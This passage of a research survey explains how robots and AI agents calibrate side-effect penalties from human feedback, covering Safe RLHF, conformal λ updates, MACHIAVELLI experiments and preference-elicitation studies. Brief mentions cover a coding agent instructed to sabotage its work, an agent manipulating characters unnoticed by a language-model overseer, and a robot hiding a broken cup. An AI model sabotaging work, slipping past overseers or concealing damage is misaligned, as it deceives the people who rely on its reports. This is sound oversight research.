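The robot first groups states with similar features. For example, it might put all the places with a vase on a hard floor in one group and those with a vase on a carpet in another. After each round of questions, it compares the new answers with its model's predictions. It then takes more of its next questions from the groups where the model was most wrong, but still asks at least one from each group.

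To choose a form of feedback f, the robot calculates a score, given here in slightly simplified form:

score(f) = ψ(f) / (V(f) · C(f)) + √(log t / n(f))

ψ(f) is the probability that the person will give this kind of feedback when asked, and C(f) is the effort it costs her. V(f) measures how badly the robot's model still fits the answers after learning from this kind of feedback, so a low value is good. The second term gives a bonus to forms that the robot has seldom used, where t is the current round and n(f) is the number of times it has received that form.

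Say the householder answers 90% of requests for approval, with an effort of 1, and 60% of requests for a correction, with an effort of 3. If V is 0.5 for approvals and 0.1 for corrections, the first terms are 1.8 and 2.0. The robot asks for a correction, although a correction takes three times the effort and she is less likely to give one.

The method can use seven forms of feedback, including approvals and corrections in which the person also states how bad the harm is. In another form, she picks the safer of two actions. If both are safe, the simulated person picks one at random and the robot marks the other as unacceptable. The robot can also track where she is looking and treat actions in that direction as acceptable. This makes sense for someone playing a video game, but if a householder stared at her vase in alarm, the robot would treat moving towards it as acceptable.

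Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated settings:

- a city in which driving over grass is mildly harmful, and over wet grass severely so
- a room in which breaking a vase is worse on a hard floor than on a carpet
- a box-pushing task with hazard zones, where wrapping the box first prevents harm
- the Atari game *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses a road and a collision with a car counts as severe harm

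The average penalty in all four was similar to or lower than that of the alternatives, which included always choosing the least demanding form of feedback, always choosing the form the person was most likely to give, and asking about random states.

Some combinations of feedback worked much better than one form alone, and their order mattered. Demonstrations were more useful before corrections in the box-pushing task but after them in the vase room. A designer could hardly predict this, which is a good argument for letting the robot adapt.

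Avoiding harm also slowed the robot down. In the city, the average cost of reaching the goal rose from 36 for a robot that ignored side effects to 49 for one that learned to avoid them, with a large margin of error. It was 51 for a robot that knew the true penalties, so the increase apparently came from being careful and not from bad learning. This method adds the task reward and the penalty together with fixed weights, so unlike a slack, it sets no upper limit on the delay.

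The researchers chose those weights and the penalties of 0, 5 and 10 for no, mild and severe harm. An earlier version of the work, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2024), used penalties of 1, 5 and 10. If the robot adds the no-harm penalty to every harmless step, raising it from 0 to 1 shortens the detours worth taking. When each step costs 1 and both weights are 1, penalties of 0 and 5 make a detour of up to five steps worthwhile to avoid one mild harm. With penalties of 1 and 5, the limit is two steps, because each harmless step then costs 2. The person's answers could be the same in both cases, because the robot asks her which actions are harmful and how severe the harm is, but not how long a detour it should take to avoid the harm. Other methods use feedback to adjust λ itself while the robot runs.

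Anand and Saisubramanian assume that people answer accurately and immediately, and that the robot already knows which kinds of feedback they like to give. They simulated the answers in three of the settings, used recordings of human players for the Atari game, and left user studies to future work. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tests with human participants whether better-chosen questions and explanations of what the robot needs to know improve what it learns. The researchers showed the robot's possible movements in simulation because acting them out could be dangerous. A safety filter would have removed the danger, but people would then have seen only acceptable behaviour and had no chance to say where it stops being acceptable.

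### When the answer depends on the situation

Even an accurate answer may hold only in the situation in which the person gave it. A householder who lets the robot cross the carpet on a dry day may not want it to do so with muddy wheels. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, give the example of a robot arm working near a stove. The arm can pass right over the stove when the stove is off, but should keep further away as it heats up. They argue that the heat changes how much distance from the stove matters, but not the person's underlying preference for safety.

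A robot that learns one weight for all situations can choose the wrong action. Suppose the householder would deduct 8 points for crossing the carpet with muddy wheels, 0 for crossing it with dry wheels, and 5 for going around. The robot should go around only when its wheels are muddy. If it has seen both situations equally often and learns the average weight of 4, it crosses the carpet every time.

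Forsey-Smerek and colleagues avoid this by having the robot learn in two steps. For each feature, it first learns a calibrated version that takes the situation into account. It shows the person two scenes and asks in which one it better respects that feature, for example by keeping a suitable distance from the stove. If the stove is off in both scenes, she can answer that they are equally good, however close the arm is. The robot then learns how much weight she gives each calibrated feature. It can reuse the calibrated features for a new task, so it doesn't have to learn about hot stoves again.

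With simulated users, the method needed about a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. This excludes the 100 to 300 questions used to learn the features, though the alternatives also had that many. The method had more trouble with situations that vary continuously. It sometimes failed to learn that a feature stops mattering altogether, such as distance from a stove when the stove is off.

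They also tested the method on 12 people, who taught a robot how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on the utensil's sharpness, and from a stove, depending on the stove's heat. Each participant answered 100 questions per feature and then rated the results without knowing which version was which. They rated every calibrated version above the uncalibrated one. Ratings improved between 25 and 50 questions and then levelled off. Fifty questions per feature is still a lot to ask of a householder, because a robot in a home would have more than these two features to learn.

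The participants also disagreed with one another. For the distance from a person, six of the 12 had broadly the same preference, and the other six described five different variations. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each had a different preference. A robot that learned its weights from one of these people could therefore keep the wrong distance for someone else.

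## How the question changes the tolerance people report

The 12 people who taught a robot about stoves and sharp utensils disagreed with one another, but one person's answers can also vary. A householder may say on Monday that the robot can splash the wall and object to it on Thursday, or answer differently when the question is worded differently. Most of the methods so far treat her answer as a measurement of a tolerance she already has, but whether it measures one depends partly on the question.

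### A score of three out of five

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, asked people directly how much of a side effect they would tolerate. They recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and checked their English and their familiarity with AI. They then invited 300 of them, all over 30, because older participants are less likely to game a survey. After discarding incomplete answers and any that took less than a minute, they had 180 responses about a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and 180 about a self-driving car that drives fast through potholes and brakes hard at stop signs.

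About 77% said they would tolerate the wet wall, 88% the bumps and 57% the hard braking. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most tolerant, the mean score was 3.06 for the robot and 3.17 for the car.

Nobody could program a robot with a tolerance of 3.06, because the score has no unit of damage. One person may give a 3 while imagining a few drops once a month, and another while imagining a soaked wall every day. The score also doesn't measure how much longer people would let the cleaning take to keep the wall dry. Setting a tolerance limit τ requires a unit of damage, and setting a penalty weight λ requires both that unit and this trade-off with task performance. The car's score also combines bumps and hard braking, which people judged very differently.

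People who say they would tolerate a side effect may mean only for a limited time. About a third of the people asked about the household robot said they might trust it less if the side effects continued. They may have been willing to put up with a wet wall while they waited for the robot to improve, but not permanently.

The survey was meant to test whether people care about minor side effects and would help prevent them, and most answers to both questions were yes. About 74% would put down a protective sheet, and most of those would pay $10 for it. But the survey did not supply the numbers for the simulations. In the driving tests, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein set the tolerance limit themselves, at various values up to 25% of the damage the car would have done in the unmodified environment.

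### Noticing a scratch and objecting to it

Asking people only about facts can produce a stricter rule than they would apply themselves, as Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms*. For example, a designer who wants to avoid vague ratings might write a rule against scratched tables, pay people to label photographs as scratched or unscratched, and train a detector on the labels.

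Researchers invented four codes, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. Each code had 2,000 images or texts, and 20 people labelled each one under each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, people did not see the rule and only said whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation if a person found any of the three. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

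The descriptive condition produced more violations under all four codes, although logically the two conditions should give the same results. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. It was often larger for borderline cases. Of the meals whose features people disagreed about, 63% got significantly different labels in the two conditions.

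Balagopalan and colleagues tested other explanations. Telling people in the descriptive condition what the judgment was for, such as whether the clothes suited an office, did not close the gap. In the normative condition, it made no significant difference whether people gave their verdict before or after the reasons, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

Models trained on the two sets of labels differed in the same way. Those trained on descriptive labels wrongly reported violations more often. Using descriptive labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or throwing away at least half of the data would.

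People may be giving the benefit of the doubt when their answer could hurt someone. Suppose a false accusation is c times as bad as a missed violation. A person who wants to minimise the expected harm should report a violation only if she thinks its probability is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when both mistakes are equally bad and 75% when a false accusation is three times as bad. In the second case, if she is 60% sure that a faint mark counts as a scratch, she will label the table as scratched but won't say that anyone broke the rule.

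It is unclear how much of this carries over to robots. Each outfit, meal, dog and comment in the experiment involved a person who might be in trouble, and nobody judged a machine. A householder may be less inclined to give a robot the benefit of the doubt, or she may be lenient because she expects a strict answer to make the robot useless.

Both kinds of question are useful for the penalised objective. Factual labels can help a robot count scratches, which is what the deviation measure does. The designer has to ask about acceptability to find out how many scratches are too many.

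### Preferences made up on the spot

A person may have no answer ready, even to a good question. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes one view on which a preference is like body temperature, which exists before anyone measures it, even if the thermometer is poor. The experiments it reviews support a different view, that people often construct a preference while answering, so the method of asking affects the result. If the preference already exists and the answers are just noisy, a robot could ask many times and take the average. If the question helps to create the answer, averaging many answers to the same question will not remove the question's effect.

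In a classic experiment on tolerating a nuisance, reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listen to a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. They asked some people whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and asked the rest neither question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. To give people a reason to answer honestly, a computer drew a random price each time, and they heard the noise and were paid that price only if it was higher than their own.

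Without a first question, people asked for 43.87 cents on average. Those who had first considered 10 cents asked for 39.82 cents, and those who had first considered 50 cents asked for 59.60 cents. Changing the sum in a hypothetical question from 10 to 50 cents therefore raised the average price people asked for the same noise by about half.

People's prices still changed sensibly with the length of the noise. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the relative values are stable but the overall level depends on whatever number came first. A robot could learn from these people that a long noise is worse than a short one, just as it can learn from a room that vases matter more than carpets. But λ is harder to learn because it depends on the overall level, which an unrelated number can shift.

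Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is. *Anchors as Semantic Primes in Value Construction* replicated it with annoying noises and random numbers, but found a smaller effect than the original study and a larger one than another replication. For ordinary goods, *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* found the effect only in choices without real consequences. Most surveys about robots would still involve such choices, since few respondents own the robot in question. A householder who approves or stops a real robot may be less affected.

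Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, attribute to most researchers the middle position that people construct their preferences when they are new to a domain. Someone who bought a robot last week is new to the domain, so her early answers deserve less weight than those she gives after living with it for a while.

Asking in several ways can also show where answers go wrong. Slovic describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where people chose between a bet that would probably win a little and a long shot that might win a lot. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. A later experiment separated the possible causes of such reversals. In nearly two-thirds of cases, people had priced the long shot at more than it was worth to them in a direct choice. A designer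 can look out for a distortion this regular, though Slovic warns that the choice doesn't necessarily show the true preference either.

The reversals finally disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People may have discovered what they wanted, or the penalties may have taught them to be consistent.

### What makes an action acceptable

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) gave 589 Americans a selection from 100 uses and treatments of AI, ranging from thanking an assistant to letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Participants marked whether each one was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability, then rated how acceptable it was. These five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in the average ratings, while risk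 and benefit alone predicted 69.6%.

This suggests that the penalised objective is incomplete, because it has terms for the benefit of the task and for disturbance but none for dishonesty. A robot that hides a broken cup behind the sofa has done no more damage than one that reports it, but most people would probably find hiding it less acceptable.

The 91.4% may be too high, because people ticked the qualities just before they rated acceptability and may have matched one to the other. Eriksson and colleagues tried to remove this influence by averaging the ticks of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, and the figure fell to 46.6%. Average ratings are also much easier to predict than individual ones. Differences between the uses accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. The rest came from differences between people and from noise, so the model would be a better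 guide to public opinion than to what one householder will accept.

In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) also asked for reasons. Their 197 participants each considered five possible systems, such as an AI lawyer or a nutrition planner. For each one, they said whether it should be developed, how confident they were, why, and what would change their mind. Some weighed drawbacks against benefits, while others appealed to a rule, for example that a certain job needs a human. Appeals to rules were more common among people who rejected a system.

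These two kinds of reasoning roughly match the two kinds of threshold. Someone who weighs side effects against benefits may be able to say how much time saved would make up for a dirty rug, which gives a λ. Someone who thinks that a robot should never enter the bedroom has a limit, and asking her to name an acceptable trade-off would misrepresent her view. Asking what would change her mind can show which kind of threshold she has.

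Acceptability can also depend on what happens before an action. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally and An (2026) had 20 students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five everyday tasks. The students most wanted to approve an email before the agent sent it, although the stakes were only moderate. They were less concerned about a higher-stakes task whose result they could check. Pochampally and An suggest this was because other people would see the email and nobody could take it back. The students also regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result a success. Twenty students are a small sample, but software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared whether they could undo an action. A deviation measure that only compares the final state with a baseline cannot detect a missing preview.

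### Testing an answer before using it

The simplest test is to ask people the same question again. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and on average people changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time. They were most consistent when nearly every consideration favoured one patient, and less so when the considerations conflicted. A smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), repeated its kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks.

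Inconsistent answers make thresholds particularly hard to measure, because a threshold is the point where the two options are equally good. Suppose a householder thinks the robot should cross the rug if this saves more than 5 minutes, and says yes to a saving of t minutes with probability 1/(1 + e^(5 − t)). She will say yes to 10 minutes more than 99% of the time, but to 5 minutes only half the time, so a single answer about 5 minutes is no better than a coin toss. Repeated answers about several savings are much more useful, because they can show which saving she accepts half the time, and that saving is her threshold.

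That works only if the threshold stays the same. If it is 7 minutes when she is relaxed and 3 when she is in a hurry, an estimate of 5 will be wrong on both occasions. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that the models agreed less as more time passed between sessions. Some people came to rely on fewer considerations, either because they were tired or because they had made up their minds. The designer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that reflect a settled view, but he can't tell them apart from the choices alone and would have to ask people why they changed their answer.

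Consistent answers can also mislead. According to *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, people's preferences shift towards what they have already chosen. A householder who says yes five times may be sticking to her first yes. Spacing the repetitions days apart and changing the order of the options, as Keswani and colleagues did, makes it harder for her to remember her earlier answers.

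The designer should also vary the format. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) opened its survey with questions about privacy, and it cites earlier findings that such questions make people more cautious afterwards. The designer could measure such an effect by leaving out the opening questions for half of the participants. Another option is to ask about actions an agent has already taken. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants reviewed such actions and marked each one as fine, not what they wanted, or not sure. The "not sure" option is useful because people who have to say yes or no will give an answer even when they have no opinion.

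Questions about trade-offs are better than ratings because their answers come in units a robot can use. "How many extra minutes would you wait to keep the rug clean?" gives a value for λ in minutes per dirty rug. "How many times a month may the robot dirty the rug, however much time it saves?" gives a value for τ. The designer still has to check that the answers grow sensibly with the amount of damage.

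Answers to the first question can also depend on the number the designer starts with. Suppose he starts with a detour of 1 minute and works up, and the householder stops agreeing after 4. On another day he starts at 20 and works down, and she first agrees at 9. The robot can then take detours of up to 4 minutes without asking, rule out those of more than 9, and ask her about those in between.

The designer should report how much the answers vary as well as their average. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give a 95% confidence interval of 3.06 ± 0.197 for the mean answer about the household robot. With 180 answers, that implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 between individuals, which is large on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging also doesn't necessarily remove the effects of noise. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* shows that even symmetric random noise can make people whose average attitude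 to risk is neutral look cautious or reckless.

The report should separate variation within one person's answers from variation between people. More questions may narrow the range if one householder's answers vary from 4 to 9 minutes, but they won't help if she always says 4 and her husband always says 9.

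## Calibrating the penalty weight from feedback

A designer can adjust the penalty weight λ using only people's judgments of whether the agent's behavior was acceptable. These judgments are easier to give than a number for how much a side effect matters. A husband and wife who can't agree how many minutes a clean rug is worth may still agree, when they come home, that tonight's mess is unacceptable. The agent starts with some value of λ, people judge what it does, and a fixed rule raises λ when they find the behavior unacceptable and lowers it when they find it acceptable.

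### Where the cost is zero

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used a rule of this kind to train a chatbot. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers the model rates highly. A single comparison mixes up how helpful an answer is with how harmful it is, so Dai and colleagues asked about the two separately. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to animal abuse, and unsafe otherwise. They also ranked pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

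The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R, and the safety data train a cost model, C, which serves as a deviation measure. The probability that people rank answer 1 as more harmful than answer 2 is modeled as σ(C₁ − C₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). This probability depends only on the difference between the two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would not change it. Rankings alone therefore can't determine the cost above which an answer is unacceptable.

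The labels supply the reference point that the survey score of 3.06 for a wet wall lacked. Dai and colleagues assign a cost of 0 to an imaginary answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. Training then pushes the costs of unsafe answers above 0 and those of safe answers below it. Under this model, an answer with a cost of 2 has an 88% probability of being unsafe, and one with a cost of −3 has a 5% probability.

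Ideally, every answer would have a cost below 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead, which is a weaker condition. If half the answers have a cost of −8 and half have a cost of 2, the average is −3, even though the answers with a cost of 2 are probably unsafe.

During training, the algorithm alternates between improving the chatbot at the current λ and updating λ:

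ln λ_new = ln λ + η · λ · (average cost − limit)

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. With λ at 1 and η at 0.04, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises λ to about 1.08, and one 2 points below lowers it to about 0.92. Because λ also appears on the right-hand side, a very small λ recovers slowly. When λ is 0.1, the same 2-point excess raises it by less than 1%.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to the test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the answers as more helpful. The rule for λ doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the researchers also collected new data in every round and, from the second round on, deliberately provoked harmful answers to find weaknesses. A more direct test compared the moving λ with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The highest and lowest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness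 at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the moving λ did. A finer sweep might have found a better fixed weight.

The designers still set the limit, the starting λ and the step size by hand. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. For a single answer, a limit of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of being unsafe, and −3 to a 5% chance. Even the zero point partly reflected the research team's judgment, because the team kept only the 70 of about 200 candidate crowdworkers who matched its answer key at least 90% of the time.

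Later methods changed the algorithm more than the source of the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that also process images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the trade-off while the model generates an answer, without changing the trained model. But *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) still describes the limit as "predefined", and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as "user-specified" and also caps λ at a preset maximum. If the model is still over the limit when λ reaches that maximum, λ can't rise any further and the model may stay over.

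### Adjusting λ while the agent works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model stays within its limit. Safe RLHF also stops adjusting λ when training ends, but a household robot will keep encountering new rooms and objects. In *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a rule that keeps adjusting an agent's caution as it works and guarantees a limit on its average loss. The loss is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad an action's outcome was. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the outcome was unacceptable and 0 if it was fine.

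In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati apply this rule to a side-effect penalty. At each step, the agent has a list of possible actions and a score U for how useful each one is. Several overseers, which can be small language models or any other scoring programs, also score each action. One action, a₀, is the baseline. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the baseline:

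Δ(a) = Σ_i |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|

The agent chooses the action with the highest U − λΔ. This is attainable utility preservation with arbitrary scores in place of the auxiliary goals and without the scaling factor, which is unnecessary because the rule adjusts λ.

Suppose a household robot has three overseers that score cleanliness, quiet and safety for breakable objects from 0 to 10. Staying on the charger is the baseline and scores 10 on all three.

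| Action | Usefulness | Overseers' scores | Penalty Δ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the rug with muddy wheels | 10 | 3, 9, 10 | 7 + 1 + 0 = 8 | 10 − 8λ |
| Go around the rug | 7 | 10, 8, 9 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | 7 − 3λ |
| Stay on the charger | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |

The robot crosses the rug when λ is below 0.6, goes around it when λ is between 0.6 and 7/3, and stays on the charger when λ is above 7/3. As in attainable utility preservation, improvements also count towards the penalty.

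After each action, the robot observes the loss and updates λ:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α)

Here α is the target violation rate. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09, and a clean step lowers it by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Nine clean steps cancel one violation, so λ stays level when one step in ten is a violation.

Suppose the householder objects every time the robot crosses the rug and never when it goes around. If λ starts at 0, the robot crosses the rug on its first seven trips, which raises λ to 0.63. It then goes around for a few trips while λ falls to 0.6, crosses again, and from then on crosses on every tenth trip.

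A moving λ can therefore mix two plans to meet a limit on average, which a fixed λ could not do. It does this by repeatedly crossing the value at which the robot switches plans. But the householder has objected every time, and fixing λ at 0.7 would have kept the robot off the rug permanently.

### Why the average loss stays near the target

The proof of the guarantee is mostly addition. Each step changes λ by η(loss − α), so after T steps λ has changed by η times the total loss minus ηαT. Rearranging this gives:

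average loss = α + (λ_T − λ_0) / (ηT)

The average can exceed α by much only if λ has risen a long way. But λ can't keep rising, because at some value, λ̄, the agent chooses the baseline in every situation. The baseline causes no loss, so λ then falls. It can therefore never be more than one step above λ̄, provided it did not start higher, and this gives the bound:

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ_0)/η + 1) / T

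The bound holds whatever situations the agent meets, even if someone chooses them to cause trouble. In the rug example, λ̄ is 7/3, and the bound is about 34% after 100 trips, 12.4% after 1,000 and 10.2% after 10,000. The robot's actual rate after 100 trips is 16%. The bound is higher because it allows for λ rising until the robot stays on its charger, though a λ of 0.6 is enough to keep it off the rug.

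Starting at λ̄ instead of 0 would lower the bound after 100 trips from 34% to 11%, but the robot would do nothing at first. Designers who tune λ by hand use the same cautious start, but here the rule lowers λ automatically in small steps.

A larger η also tightens the bound, since λ reaches a safe value sooner, but each violation causes a bigger jump in caution. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy square among pedestrians whose movements came from a real recording, with a target distance of 2 metres from the nearest person. With the three larger values of η they tried, the robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without touching anyone. With the smallest, it took 20 seconds and hit someone, because λ rose too slowly as people came near. A robot with no penalty crossed in under 9 seconds but also collided, and one with a large fixed penalty never reached the other side. Even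 in the successful runs, the robot came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of someone, because the rule controls only the average.

### What has to be true

The guarantee depends on the baseline being harmless. Staying on a charger usually is, but stopping a moving car is not. Lekeufack and colleagues require only that a cautious enough setting bring the average loss down within some fixed number of steps, which allows for a robot that needs time to brake.

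The agent must also learn the loss after each action. Overman and Bayati prove that some departures from this do little damage. If every verdict arrives within D steps, the bound rises by D/T, which shrinks to zero over time. Random errors that cancel out on average also matter less over time, but the effect of errors in one direction persists. If the householder notices only half of the muddy crossings, the rule holds the crossings she notices at 10% and the real rate settles at 20%. If she is out and the robot treats her silence as approval, every unseen violation makes it less careful.

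People tend to report more violations when asked about facts than when asked for a judgment, so a robot that asks "Is there mud on the rug?" would probably end up with a higher λ than one that asks "Was that unacceptable?", even with the same α.

The method also assumes that every action other than the baseline has a penalty above zero. Suppose the robot has another route, which pulls a lamp cable loose. This route has a usefulness of 6, and all three overseers give it the same scores as staying on the charger, so its penalty is zero and its total is 6 at every λ. The robot crosses the rug until λ reaches 0.5, then switches to the cable route. The householder objects on every trip, and each objection raises λ by 0.09, which lowers the total for the harmless route around the rug but not for the cable route. The robot therefore keeps pulling the cable loose while λ rises forever. The controller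 of the chemical plant had a similar problem.

A penalty slightly above zero would satisfy the assumption, but the agent might then take a very long time to learn. If a harmful action gains 10 points over the baseline and the overseers give it a penalty of 5, a λ of 2 is enough to stop it. If they hardly notice the harm and give it a penalty of 0.1, λ has to reach 100. If λ starts at 0 and rises by 0.09 with each violation, that takes more than 1,100 violations.

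### Text games and a seasonal grid

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which a player often has to choose between winning and behaving well. The benchmark defines 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as deception and stealing. One language model rated the usefulness of each action, and five calls to a weaker model acted as overseers for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest violations. An action caused a loss only if it involved more violations than the baseline, so the least bad action had a loss of zero even when every option was bad.

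The experiments used two games, *Hero of Kendrickstone* and *Pendragon Rising*, each run ten times for 100 steps, with λ starting at 0 and η at 0.1.

| Setting | *Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| α = 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| α = 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| α = 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
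| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In *Kendrickstone*, the agent with a 15% target earned about as much reward as the one without a penalty and committed far fewer violations. Differences of a few points in reward may be due to chance, since rewards varied by 7 to 13 points between runs. Overman and Bayati suggest that good behaviour is often rewarded in *Kendrickstone*. It is rewarded less in *Pendragon*, where even the agent with the loosest target earned about a fifth less than the one without a penalty.

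The violation rates are close to their targets, but the formula for the average loss already limits how far they can exceed them. With η at 0.1 and 100 steps, the excess is at most a tenth of the final λ. In *Kendrickstone*, the highest λ in a run averaged 0.82 or less, so the excess could hardly be more than about 8 percentage points. The rewards are more informative because the formula doesn't determine them. Overman and Bayati also report rates near the target for a coding agent they had told to sabotage some of its work.

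A language model also counted the violations in the games, following the benchmark's definitions. The results therefore show that the rule can keep the recorded violation rate near a target, but not that people would have found the remaining behaviour tolerable. If the model overlooked subtle manipulation, the agent could manipulate other characters without λ rising.

An experiment in the appendix compares the moving λ with attainable utility preservation at a fixed λ. An agent crosses a grid with eight species of animal, whose numbers rise and fall in a 50-step cycle. The loss is 1 if the agent ends up in a cell with any animals, and the baseline is to stay put. The agent with λ fixed at 0.2 had a violation rate of 22.5%. The calibrated agent, with α set to 22.5%, had a rate of 22.9% and earned more reward, 70 against 62. Its violation rate also varied less between runs, with a standard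 deviation of 0.1 percentage points against 1.3.

The researchers also ran both agents for 70 steps on the same summer and winter grids. In summer, when animals were plentiful, the calibrated agent did less harm than the fixed agent (61 against 88), measured by the number of animals in the cells each occupied. In winter it did more (55 against 19) because the rule had lowered λ when animals became scarce. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, since fewer animals are at risk in each cell and the agent explores more. But over both seasons the calibrated agent did slightly more harm (116 against 107). The loss treats a cell with one animal the same as a cell with ten, so nothing in the rule favored less harm overall.

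This test also doesn't quite fit the theory, because the baseline is not always harmless. If an animal appears in the cell where the agent is waiting, that counts as harm. This may partly explain why the fixed agent waited longer than the calibrated one in summer and still did more harm.

### From λ to α

This method removes the need to choose λ, but someone has to choose α and decide what counts as a loss. A householder can understand an α of "one trip in ten" but not a λ of 0.67, and she can keep a tally to check whether the robot stays within the target. She can also base the target on experience. If a human cleaner did something she objected to on one visit in fifty, she might reasonably ask for the same rate from a robot.

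However, that comparison works only if she and the designer count the same thing. The rule counts steps, and a step could be a whole visit or a single movement. If it is a visit, an α of 2% allows about one bad visit a year for a robot that cleans weekly. If it is a movement and the robot makes 500 per visit, the same α allows ten unacceptable movements on each visit. The method works with either definition, just as a deviation measure could count a stack of plates as one object or as twelve.

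The choice of units also still matters. If the overseers' scores were ten times as large, the rule would reach the smaller λ by itself, but each adjustment would be ten times as large relative to λ, so the designer would have to reduce η to match.

Defining the loss is harder still. If every unacceptable outcome has a loss of 1, a muddy rug counts as much as a flooded kitchen, and a rate target does little to prevent a disaster that happens only once. The designer could instead give the flood a loss of 1 and a scratch 0.1, but then he has to decide that ten scratches are as bad as one flood. With α at 10%, a robot that made a scratch at every step would also be exactly on target. To avoid such results, he needs relative weights for different kinds of damage, which are the sort of numbers feedback was supposed to supply.

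The meaning of α also depends on how strict the judge is. Someone who objects to every faint mark may accept 10%, but someone who objects only to broken heirlooms would find it far too high. The experiments can't show whether 5, 10 or 15% is right, because a looser target brought more reward in both games, and somebody has to decide whether the extra reward is worth the extra violations.

A rate also doesn't reflect how little the agent gains from a violation. Suppose breaking a cup saves the robot 1 point and has a penalty of 5, so the robot breaks it only if λ is below 0.2. With λ fixed at 1, it never does. If λ instead starts at 1 and the rule lowers it by 0.01 after every clean step, the robot breaks the cup after 81 clean steps. The designer could prevent this by setting a minimum for λ, and the bound would still hold as long as the minimum was not above λ̄. In their coding experiment,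 Overman and Bayati kept λ from falling below zero, since a negative λ would reward the agent for departing from the baseline. But a minimum high enough to protect the cup would be another penalty weight chosen by hand.

A householder might want a rate of zero for anything unacceptable, which the rule allows by setting α to 0. Violations then raise λ and steps without violations leave it unchanged, so the robot in the rug example would stop crossing the rug after six or seven trips and never cross it again. But λ could never fall on its own. If one awkward room pushed it above 7/3, the robot would also refuse to go around the rug, and it would stay on its charger until someone lowered λ by hand.

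## How language-model agents learn what they may disturb

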